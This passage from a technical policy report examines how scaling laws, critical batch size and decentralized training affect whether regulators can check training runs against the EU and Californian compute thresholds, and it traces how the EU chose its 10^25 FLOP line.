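The last layer turns the network's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. OpenAI's warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted 1.57 billion tokens. For small models, that was at least as long as the ideal training run. Learning rate decay, which DeepMind had suspected as the cause, made little difference.

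These results partly vindicate Kaplan and colleagues' use of the critical batch size to correct their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and optimizer directly but reintroduced the other two mistakes, they got 0.72, so the correction did about as much as retraining with better batch sizes would have. The rest of the error came from an uncounted layer and a long warmup, which measuring gradient noise could not have revealed.

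Porian and colleagues found that each model had a best batch size and did worse with smaller batches. This finding fits less well with McCandlish and colleagues' theory of the critical batch size, under which any batch well below that size should use data about equally efficiently. Porian and colleagues suggest that further tuning of the optimizer might remove the discrepancy.

They also found that OpenAI's mistakes had largely cancelled out in the relation between compute and loss. The long warmup and large batches made the loss too high, while the missing layer made the compute figure too low. As a result, the loss curve from the reproduced setup nearly matched the one from the fully corrected setup. OpenAI's law could therefore forecast loss fairly well over this range, even though it was a poor guide to how large a model to build.

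### What each rule recommends at 10^25 FLOP

The table shows each rule extrapolated to the European threshold. The figures for Porian and colleagues are based on an assumed ratio of 16 tokens per parameter, the top of the narrow range they found on RefinedWeb.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the batch correction | 46 trillion | 36 billion |
| OpenAI, after the batch correction | 6.5 trillion | 260 billion |
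| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 280 billion | 5.9 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 150 billion | 11 trillion |
| Porian and colleagues, tuned | 320 billion | 5.2 trillion |

The corrected OpenAI figures assume very small batches. At the critical batch size, the run would use twice the minimum compute, and the recommendation would become a model with 3.9 trillion parameters trained on 430 billion tokens. That is still about 14 times as many parameters as DeepMind's first method gives.

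DeepMind's own methods give estimates of the best model size that differ by almost a factor of two. That difference should have little effect on compute, since Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A model 23 times too large is far outside that range. Compute can stand in for loss only if developers divide it sensibly between model size and training data, and the best available advice on how to do this in 2020 was badly wrong at this scale.

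### Forecasting loss before a run

GPT-4 provides the strongest historical evidence that developers can predict loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results. The forecast accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code that was not in the training data.

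OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a Python programming test. The forecasts were good for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group, and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. The company withheld GPT-4's size and training compute and plotted the loss curve against compute relative to GPT-4's, so a regulator could see that the method worked but could not use the curve to find the loss at 10^25 FLOP.

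More recent forecasts are easier to check. Marin, an open project for training language models, publishes its predictions before its runs. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that Marin predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the run's compute. Training the model took 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold. An error of 0.2% in loss corresponds to an error of about 4% in compute under the 2020 scaling exponent.

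Marin then trained a mixture-of-experts model with the same compute, using 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 and the model achieved a lower one. This is good for a developer but awkward for a regulator, because the model was better than predicted from its compute.

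Errors are somewhat larger across a broader collection of models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of 24 larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a more flexible formula. Under the 2020 exponent, a 1.34% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 30% in compute. In a separate test, a power law without a floor on loss, like OpenAI's from 2020, underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50.

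Accurate forecasts also require extensive tuning of the small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size revealed no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Even then, the paper warns, extrapolation compounds small errors. Standard error bars may understate the uncertainty. In a simulation, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow beyond the range of compute used for fitting.

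### When the recipe changes

OpenAI based its forecast for GPT-4 on small models trained with the same methods. Such forecasts show that compute predicts loss within a training recipe, but they give much less reason to expect the same curve to hold for another developer. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) states that uncertainty grows steadily with distance from the small runs, whereas a change in optimization or data can alter the curve itself.

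Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of the constants in their scaling laws depended on the tokenizer and had no fundamental meaning. Estimates of the best way to divide compute between parameters and training tokens also vary. At Llama 3's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, DeepMind's first method would give about 550 billion parameters and 11.5 trillion tokens, whereas Meta's own small runs suggested 402 billion and 16.55 trillion.

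The choice of training data can shift the curve further. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports results from over 500 models trained with between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. Training on documents selected for their resemblance to benchmark questions matched the benchmark accuracy of a strong existing data filter with 2.1 times less compute, and that of unfiltered data with 4.7 times less. If the larger gain persisted at a thousand times the compute of the largest of these runs, a run of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP would match an unfiltered run at the European threshold.

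The formula for critical batch size has the same weakness, since its constants come from one data set, one tokenizer and models no larger than 1.5 billion parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) uses a scaling law with separate terms for model size, batch size and the number of steps, rather than correcting compute afterwards. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of a poorly chosen batch size from the same fit that predicts the loss.

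## New measurements of critical batch size, 2024 to 2026

The 2020 formula calculated a model's critical batch size from its loss. Newer experiments suggest that critical batch size depends more on the amount of training data, and that the gradient noise scale can be a very poor estimate of it for language models. Researchers have also started to define critical batch size in different ways, so their numbers need some conversion before they can be compared.

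### Data or model size

Developers usually train larger models on more data, so it is hard to tell whether model size or the amount of data raises the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, varied the two separately. They trained Transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, and counted the steps needed to reach a target loss at each batch size. Developers normally lower the learning rate on a schedule that depends on knowing the run's length in advance. Zhang and colleagues kept the rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters, so they could continue each run until it reached the target.

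They defined the critical batch size as the size at which a run needs 20% more data than it would with small batches. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues had defined it as the size at which the data requirement doubles. By their trade-off formula, the 20% point is at about a fifth of that size.

With about 20 tokens per parameter, the critical size grew as the 0.47 power of model size. With the data held at 3.07 billion tokens, the exponent fell to 0.087, so a model ten times larger had a critical size only 22% larger. For a 302-million-parameter model trained on varying amounts of data, the fit was

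critical batch size (20% definition) ≈ 22.9 × tokens^0.47

Training on ten times as much data triples the critical batch size. Lengthening the context from 512 to 4,096 tokens or making the model deeper instead of wider made little difference.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found nearly the same exponent, 0.462, with a different data set, a different learning rate schedule and the 2018 definition. They trained models on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of final loss against data, then used the curves to estimate how much data each batch size would need to reach the same loss. The critical batch sizes of models of different sizes fell roughly on one line when plotted against data, but not when plotted against loss, which is evidence against the 2020 formula. The exponent rose to around 0.5 when they included their larger runs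 in the fit, so it is less settled than the agreement suggests.

The 2020 formula gave a critical batch size of about 14 million tokens for GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues' formula, converted to the 2018 definition, gives about 28 million for GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. At its actual batch size of 3.2 million tokens, GPT-3 would have used 11% more compute than the minimum under the second formula, instead of 23% under the first.

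### Branching from a checkpoint

Merrill and colleagues measured the critical size at particular moments within a run. They used OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data and checkpoints are public. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Their method has five steps:

1. Load a checkpoint and note the batch size and learning rate at that point.
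2. Start several copies, or branches. Multiply the batch size of each by a different number k, such as 1 to 8, and its learning rate by the square root of k.
3. Train every branch on 2 billion more tokens, which gives the loss time to recover from the sudden change.
4. Smooth the losses and compare their final values.
5. Pick the largest batch whose loss is at most 0.01 above that of every smaller batch.

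The method assumes that a branch that has caught up with the others after 2 billion tokens will stay level with them, but it assumes nothing about curvature.

For both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues then trained a new 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that followed this growth. They started at 1,024 documents and doubled it after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. The table compares this run with two others at fixed batch sizes. All three used 608 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion tokens of further training, during which the learning rate fell to zero.

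| Batch size, in documents | Steps saved | Loss after pretraining | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The run with a growing batch size had the lowest loss, although the run with small batches was slightly better at predicting the correct answers to benchmark questions. All three runs used the same compute, so the 43% reduction in steps does not affect whether a run crosses a threshold set in FLOP.

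The run with the largest batches ended only 0.002 above the one with the smallest, which is surprising because its batch size was supposedly too large for most of the run. This suggests that the branching method may underestimate how large a batch can be used over a whole run.

The plateau also conflicts with the power law. If the critical size stops growing at 17 million tokens, its average over a run of any length cannot exceed 17 million. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 36 million for the 15.6 trillion tokens of the largest Llama 3 model, or about 180 million under the 2018 definition. But these figures extrapolate to over 600 times as much data as their 302-million-parameter model saw. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the growth they observed would produce the power law.

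### Why the noise scale can be so wrong

Merrill and colleagues also measured the simplified noise scale at OLMo checkpoints, comparing gradients from single documents with gradients from batches of 64. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size they had found by branching. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two also followed different trends, so multiplying the noise scale by a constant would not make it match the critical batch size.

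Uneven curvature can produce errors this large. If the parameters don't interact, the full noise scale is a weighted average of each parameter's ratio of gradient variance to squared gradient, with extra weight on parameters along which the loss curves sharply, which the simplified version leaves out. In the earlier example with a true gradient of (3, 4) and variances of 2,400 and 100, the two ratios are 267 and 6. The simplified noise scale is 100, but the full one could be anywhere between 6 and 267, depending on the curvature. A language model has billions of parameters, and their ratios can differ by much more. The curvature also changes during training, so the error can change too.

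The Adam optimizer breaks further assumptions:

- **Step direction.** Steps no longer follow the batch gradient, because Adam's rescaling makes parameters with noisy gradients move less.
- **Memory.** Adam averages gradients over many steps, whereas the derivation considers only the current batch.
- **Learning rate.** For SGD with small batches, the best learning rate grows in proportion to batch size. For Adam, theory favours the square root.

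*Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the gradient noise scale for optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient component. Adam resembles these optimizers. Noise matters for them when it flips a sign. The new version divides the sum of the components' standard deviations by the sum of the components' absolute values, then squares the result. In the two-parameter example, it gives 71 instead of 100.

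Naganuma and colleagues used this noise scale to enlarge the batch during training. On a 160-million-parameter model, Signum, a sign-based optimizer with momentum, matched the loss of small-batch training with about two-thirds fewer steps. On a 1-billion-parameter model, Signum needed only 12% fewer steps, and AdamW, the common variant of Adam, never reached the loss of the fixed-batch run. They say that accounting for the running averages in AdamW remains an open problem.

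Aach and colleagues found a much smaller error in the original noise scale. Their data set covers 433 training runs, including language models with up to 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size for language models and image generators and overestimated it for an image classifier, but not by orders of magnitude. However, they used the 20% definition of critical batch size, while the theory equates the noise scale with the 2018 definition. By the trade-off formula, the shortfall for language models would be about five times larger under the 2018 definition.

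They argue that Merrill and colleagues measured something closer to the largest batch that doesn't disrupt training. A rough calculation supports them. Halfway through a run of 600 billion tokens, another 2 billion tokens add 0.7% to the compute, which under the 2020 exponent lowers a loss of 2.6 by about 0.001. A branch that recovered from the change in batch size but made no further progress would therefore pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01. The difference between the two groups' definitions explains some of the disagreement, but it doesn't obviously explain why the noise scale followed a different trend in the larger OLMo model.

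### Mixture-of-experts models and Muon

The Allen Institute has since used growing batches to train a mixture-of-experts model with 23.1 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 2.07 trillion tokens in which the batch grew in six jumps from about 1 million to 25 million tokens. The final size is well above the plateau for the earlier OLMo models. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues did not measure this model's critical batch size, so the run shows that training with such large batches is workable but not whether it wastes data.

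Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size left visible bends in the loss curve at the later batch size increases. In other tuning runs, an exponent of 0.53 worked better than the square root's 0.5. The difference is only 2% in learning rate for each doubling of the batch, and Tao and colleagues present 0.53 as a setting that suits their models, not a general law. They note that the critical batch size indicates when a larger batch is useful, but not which learning rate to use with it.

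Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's update as a matrix and equalizes its strength across directions. In the experiments in *Muon* (2025), it needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, and its advantage in tokens grew with batch size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also found that the advantage did not shrink at large batch sizes. But in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), which tested a 320-million-parameter model, the advantage narrowed at the largest batches. Higher momentum also made the critical batch size smaller in those tests.

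Muon's better-supported advantage is that it needs less compute at ordinary batch sizes. Halving the compute needed to reach a given loss matters as much for a threshold as moving from the critical batch size to a very small one, but it doesn't slow the run.

Another new method may allow larger batches than the power law implies. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, for models trained on 10.4 billion tokens, the best achievable loss changed by no more than 0.004 between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula puts the 20% point for that much data at 1.2 million tokens.

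### How much an error matters for a threshold

The table shows the effect of training to a fixed loss at different multiples of the true critical batch size, using the 2018 definition. The last column gives the minimum compute needed to reach the same loss as a run that uses exactly the European threshold's compute at that batch size.

| Batch size ÷ critical size | Steps ÷ minimum | Compute ÷ minimum | Minimum compute of a run that lands on 10^25 FLOP |
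|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 10 | 10^24 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 100 | 10^23 |

Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum compute, which is the amount a run would need with very small batches. If developers stay at or below the critical size, batch size can change which side of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP a run falls on only when its minimum compute is between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A run with a minimum of 10^25 FLOP would use 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the critical size, a fifth of the Californian threshold.

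Raising that run's compute to 10^26 would take a batch nine times the critical size. Compared with training at the critical size, the developer would pay about $180 million more in chip rental at September 2026 prices and take 44% fewer steps. A developer might do this by mistake but would soon stop.

For language models, the known errors in the noise scale mostly make its estimates of the critical batch size too low. A developer who followed an estimate 100 times too low would use 1% more compute than the minimum, but about 50 times as many steps as at the critical size. Training would take longer, but the compute counted toward a legal threshold would barely change. An estimate that is too high, as with the house-number classifier in the 2018 experiments, is worse because following it can substantially increase compute.

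If the developer fixes the number of tokens instead of the loss, overshooting the critical batch size raises the loss rather than the compute. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on the same amount of data at eight batch sizes, adjusting the optimizer for each. The loss was 2.563 with 252 sequences per batch and 2.891 with 8,064. Under the 2020 exponent, this is roughly the difference that a tenfold change in compute would make, yet both models have the same FLOP count. In either case, overshooting makes a threshold cover weaker models than intended. It cannot help a strong model stay below the threshold, because no batch size brings the compute below the minimum needed to reach a given loss.

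Developers can sometimes avoid a compute threshold by using smaller batches. A run planned for 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the critical batch size could reach the same loss with just under 10^25 FLOP if the developer cut the batch size to a tenth, but it would need 5.5 times as many steps. A developer whose batch is already far below the critical size can save little more compute this way.

Researchers' tenfold disagreement about the critical batch size would not change the status of the largest Llama 3 model under either law. If the critical size was 180 million tokens, the minimum compute for the model's loss would be 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its largest batch of 16 million tokens added about 9% to that. If the critical size was the OLMo plateau of 17 million, the minimum would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the same batch nearly doubled it. Both minimums are between the two legal thresholds.

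### Whether a regulator could check it

The least demanding check would use training logs. A regulator would need the squared length of the gradient at two batch sizes, recorded at regular intervals, along with the loss, batch size, learning rate and number of tokens processed. Aach and colleagues recorded similar quantities for all their runs. But as in the 2018 experiments, the noise scale depended heavily on the learning rate. It changed almost tenfold in their language models when the rate rose by factors of 8 and 16, so a regulator could calculate it correctly and still not know the critical batch size.

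Branching gives a more direct measurement but requires much more access. The regulator would need the training data, the code, the learning rate schedule and checkpoints that include the optimizer's running averages. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3, running eight branches of 2 billion tokens each at ten checkpoints would take about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the original run, and cost around $900,000 in chip rental. The branches would probably need to be longer, and so cost more, because at a batch size of 16 million tokens, 2 billion tokens allow only 125 steps for the loss to recover. The result also depends on the auditor's choices. Merrill and colleagues describe their tolerance of 0.01 as arbitrary and acknowledge that the batch sizes tested can influence the conclusion.

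A regulator could measure a smaller model instead, since several groups found that model size has little effect on critical batch size. But the small model would have to match the large one in most other respects. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) found different critical batch sizes on different data sets. The result can also depend on how performance is measured. For models that predict users' behaviour, *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports a critical batch size of about 570 examples when judged by loss, but only about a third of that when judged by how well the models ranked their top predictions.

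Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the noise scale and the best batch size. *Two Clocks* (2026) reports that the critical batch size for reinforcement learning on language models changes with the learning rate unless the developer retunes the rate for each batch size. A measurement from pretraining would therefore be of little use for estimating the critical batch size in later stages.

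Developers currently publish little that would help. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that developers have not disclosed the principles behind the changing batch sizes in large runs. A regulator who wanted only a rough correction could ask for the batch size at each stage and the total number of tokens, then apply the power law. This would identify a run with a grossly oversized batch, but it would be too uncertain to determine whether a run within a factor of two of a threshold exceeds it.

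## How critical batch size limits the speed of a training run

A developer can spread one optimizer step over many chips but cannot take two steps at once, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. The critical batch size therefore limits how fast a run can absorb compute. This is the strongest regulatory use for batch statistics, and the reasoning fits in one line:

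minimum training time = (training tokens / batch size) × minimum time per step

The number of training tokens divided by the batch size gives the number of steps. Each step has a minimum duration, because the data has to pass through every layer in order and the chips have to exchange results. An outsider who could estimate the token count, the batch size and the minimum step duration would know roughly how long a run must last and how many chips could usefully work on it.

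### A worked example

Training the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 975,000 steps with batches of 16 million tokens. At the speed Meta reported for its 16,384 chips, those steps would take about 67 days, or 6 seconds each. More chips would shorten each step until fixed delays prevented further gains. The table assumes, for illustration, that this limit is one second per step and that every chip remains as efficient as Meta's were.

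| Case | Batch size | Steps | Time per step | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's cluster | 16 million tokens | 975,000 | 6 seconds | 16,384 | 67 days |
| Shortest possible steps | 16 million tokens | 975,000 | 1 second | 97,000 | 11 days |
| Critical batch size doubles | 32 million tokens | 487,500 | 1 second | 195,000 | 5.6 days |

In the last row, the critical batch size has also doubled, perhaps because of a better optimizer, so the larger batches waste no extra data. Under the 2018 trade-off formula, if the critical size stayed at 16 million tokens, batches of 32 million tokens would cut the number of training steps by only 25% and raise the compute by 50%.

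### The largest run in three months

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used this reasoning to estimate the largest run that could finish in three months. They modelled a simplified Transformer as a stack of blocks, each with two large matrix multiplications, and assumed 20 training tokens per parameter. Their absolute limit for a dense model follows in five steps:

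1. In each optimizer step, the data passes through all the blocks forwards and then backwards. With 100 blocks, that makes 400 multiplications in sequence.
2. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, however many chips share it. This allows for the 4.5 microseconds they measured on an Nvidia A100 and for delays between chips.
3. An optimizer step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
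4. Ninety days leaves time for 2.16 billion steps. With batches of 4 million tokens, the model sees 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
5. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 430 trillion parameters, and the rule for training compute gives 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Doubling the batch size doubles the number of tokens the model can train on in the three months. The model can then also have twice as many parameters, so the largest possible run uses four times the compute. Doubling the duration has the same effect.

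Chips become inefficient long before a run reaches this limit. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it works at full speed only on large matrices. Dividing a model among more chips gives each one smaller matrices and more data to exchange. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide each run. In simulated three-month runs on H100s, at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models, chips fell below 80% of the speed that a single chip can sustain.

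These estimates are optimistic in one respect, because the simulated chips never fail. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A step cannot finish until every chip finishes its part, so a single failure can stall the whole run.

Even the lower limit is 2,000 times the European threshold and 200 times the Californian one. Because the limit grows with the square of a run's duration, it also implies a rough minimum duration for smaller runs. At good efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take at least about two days and one of 10^26 about six. Finishing that fast would require some 145,000 and 450,000 H100s respectively, but a regulator cannot assume that a run near either threshold will last for months.

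### One exponent, five orders of magnitude

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation assumes that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute, starting from about 4 million tokens at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. They derived this exponent from the idea that the critical batch size depends on how far the loss is above its floor. Researchers at DeepSeek had reported faster growth, with an exponent of about 0.33. Using that exponent in the simulation raised the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, a figure Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider "rather optimistic". They also wrote that the growth of critical batch sizes had received little attention relative to its importance.

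The newer measurements fall between these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows as the 0.47 power of the number of training tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, training tokens grow as the square root of compute, so the critical batch size grows as about the 0.235 power of compute. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simpler formulas, this raises the efficient limit to around 3 × 10^29 FLOP and the absolute limit to around 2 × 10^33 FLOP. If the critical batch size instead stays at 17 million tokens, where Merrill and colleagues saw it level off, the efficient limit is somewhat below 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

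This ceiling is too uncertain to be of much use for judging runs far larger than today's. Such runs would probably become unaffordable before they reached it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that renting the chips for 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices.

### Rules about capacity

The 2023 US executive order also had a reporting threshold for computing clusters. It applied to clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). This threshold was set in compute per unit of time, which the critical batch size limits. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at the 41% efficiency Meta achieved, would perform 10^25 FLOP in just under three days and 10^26 in four weeks.

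Regulators can find such clusters because they are large and use a lot of power. Ansari lists this among the main reasons for regulating compute, and lists distributed training among the main threats to the approach. The severity of that threat depends on whether a large run needs one big, tightly connected site.

### Splitting a run between distant data centres

Large batches make it easier to train a model in several places. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The chips are at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Epoch AI extrapolates from Bergsma and colleagues' results to estimate a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a training set of 2,000 trillion tokens. At that batch size, the run needs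 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days allows 4.8 seconds per step.

A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, and with enough bandwidth the sites could exchange all their gradients in under a quarter of a second. Epoch AI estimated that this would add at most five days to the run, and that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. But with batches of 4 million tokens, the same run would need 500 million steps of 17 milliseconds each, which is less than the signal's travel time. A larger critical batch size therefore weakens the case that a large run needs a single site, while also increasing the amount of compute a run can use.

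Companies have already distributed training on a smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because these are simpler to run. The 23 sites in its example would also be conspicuous, since each would draw between 300 and 800 megawatts.

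### Training with infrequent communication

In Epoch AI's example, the sites exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a method from Google DeepMind, has sites communicate far less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, typically for 30 or more steps. The sites then average the changes in their parameters, and a second optimizer applies the average to a shared model, which every site copies before starting again.

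In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training. They tuned both methods on models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the fitted trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion. At 10 billion parameters, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.090, DiLoCo with two copies reached 2.086, and DiLoCo with four reached 2.096. DiLoCo used less than a hundredth of the communication. Under the 2020 exponent, the slightly higher loss with four copies is equivalent to training with about 6% less compute.

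DiLoCo also worked best with larger batches. Charles and colleagues' fits put the best batch size, meaning the one with the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens, at 2.5 times that of ordinary training for two copies at 2.4 billion parameters, and 3.3 times at 10 billion. These figures don't measure the critical batch size, but if it also rose by a factor of 3.3, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits would rise about elevenfold. Part of the benefit comes from the second optimizer alone. With a single copy, which saves no communication, DiLoCo performed almost as well when the batch size quadrupled, whereas ordinary training became much worse.

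*MuLoCo* replaces the AdamW optimizer inside DiLoCo with Muon. It reports that this allows much larger batches and remains competitive with ordinary training at 15 billion parameters. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), MuLoCo's loss with eight copies was over 2% lower than standard DiLoCo's.

Training with many copies of a model uses compute less efficiently. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from Charles and colleagues' results that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 copies suggests that a run would need six times as many FLOP for the same performance. A FLOP threshold would then cover weaker models when developers train them with many copies.

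### What decentralized runs have achieved

In April 2026 Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing connections between data centres can provide. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a training method in which the sites don't wait for one another, so if one fails, the others keep running. In tests with Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

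Other groups have pooled chips from separate contributors over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such pretraining run at the time. Each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and exchanged heavily compressed updates with the others every 30 steps. The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and with Meta's Llama 2, trained in a conventional cluster. The compute figures come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

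| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Single cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% |

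Covenant-72B scored higher than Llama 2 on MMLU with a little over half the compute, although Llama 2 did better on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. But it does show that this method can produce a model about as good as a conventionally trained one from 2023.

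Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs, but were growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. It thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. Reaching the European threshold would take much less compute than catching up, and at 20-fold growth it would happen about a year after Covenant-72B. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

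Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* asks whether decentralized training will "break compute thresholds for good". A threshold on total operations still applies whether a run uses one site or twenty. But decentralized training makes it less reliable to assume that an outsider can spot every run above the threshold by looking for one very large data centre. Frontier runs would still require several large sites, so for them this assumption needs only a small change. It is weaker for runs near 10^25 FLOP.

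### A limit on speed is not a measure of danger

The minimum-time argument can help a regulator plan. For example, under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline assumptions, a run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s would take at least 20 days at good efficiency, so a developer who reported finishing one in a week would need to explain how.

But the calculation does not measure what a model can do. The efficient limit for a three-month run was 3 × 10^27 FLOP with Nvidia's V100 chips and 3 × 10^28 with the later A100s. A threshold set at this limit would have risen tenfold with the new chips, even though a model trained with 10^28 FLOP would have been no less dangerous than before.

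## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The European Union chose its threshold based on the most advanced models at the time. Early drafts of the AI Act regulated AI systems by their use. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the arrival of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT during the negotiations led lawmakers to add separate rules for them and to use training compute to identify the ones that needed the most oversight. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on the law in December 2023.

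The European Commission explains in a set of questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. It adds that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros, citing a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI. Lawmakers had settled on the number before that estimate came out, so it can't have been their original reason. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), experts working for the Commission, had to infer the reason. They wrote in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* that the threshold was "likely established to capture" models as capable as the best at the time of drafting. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold.

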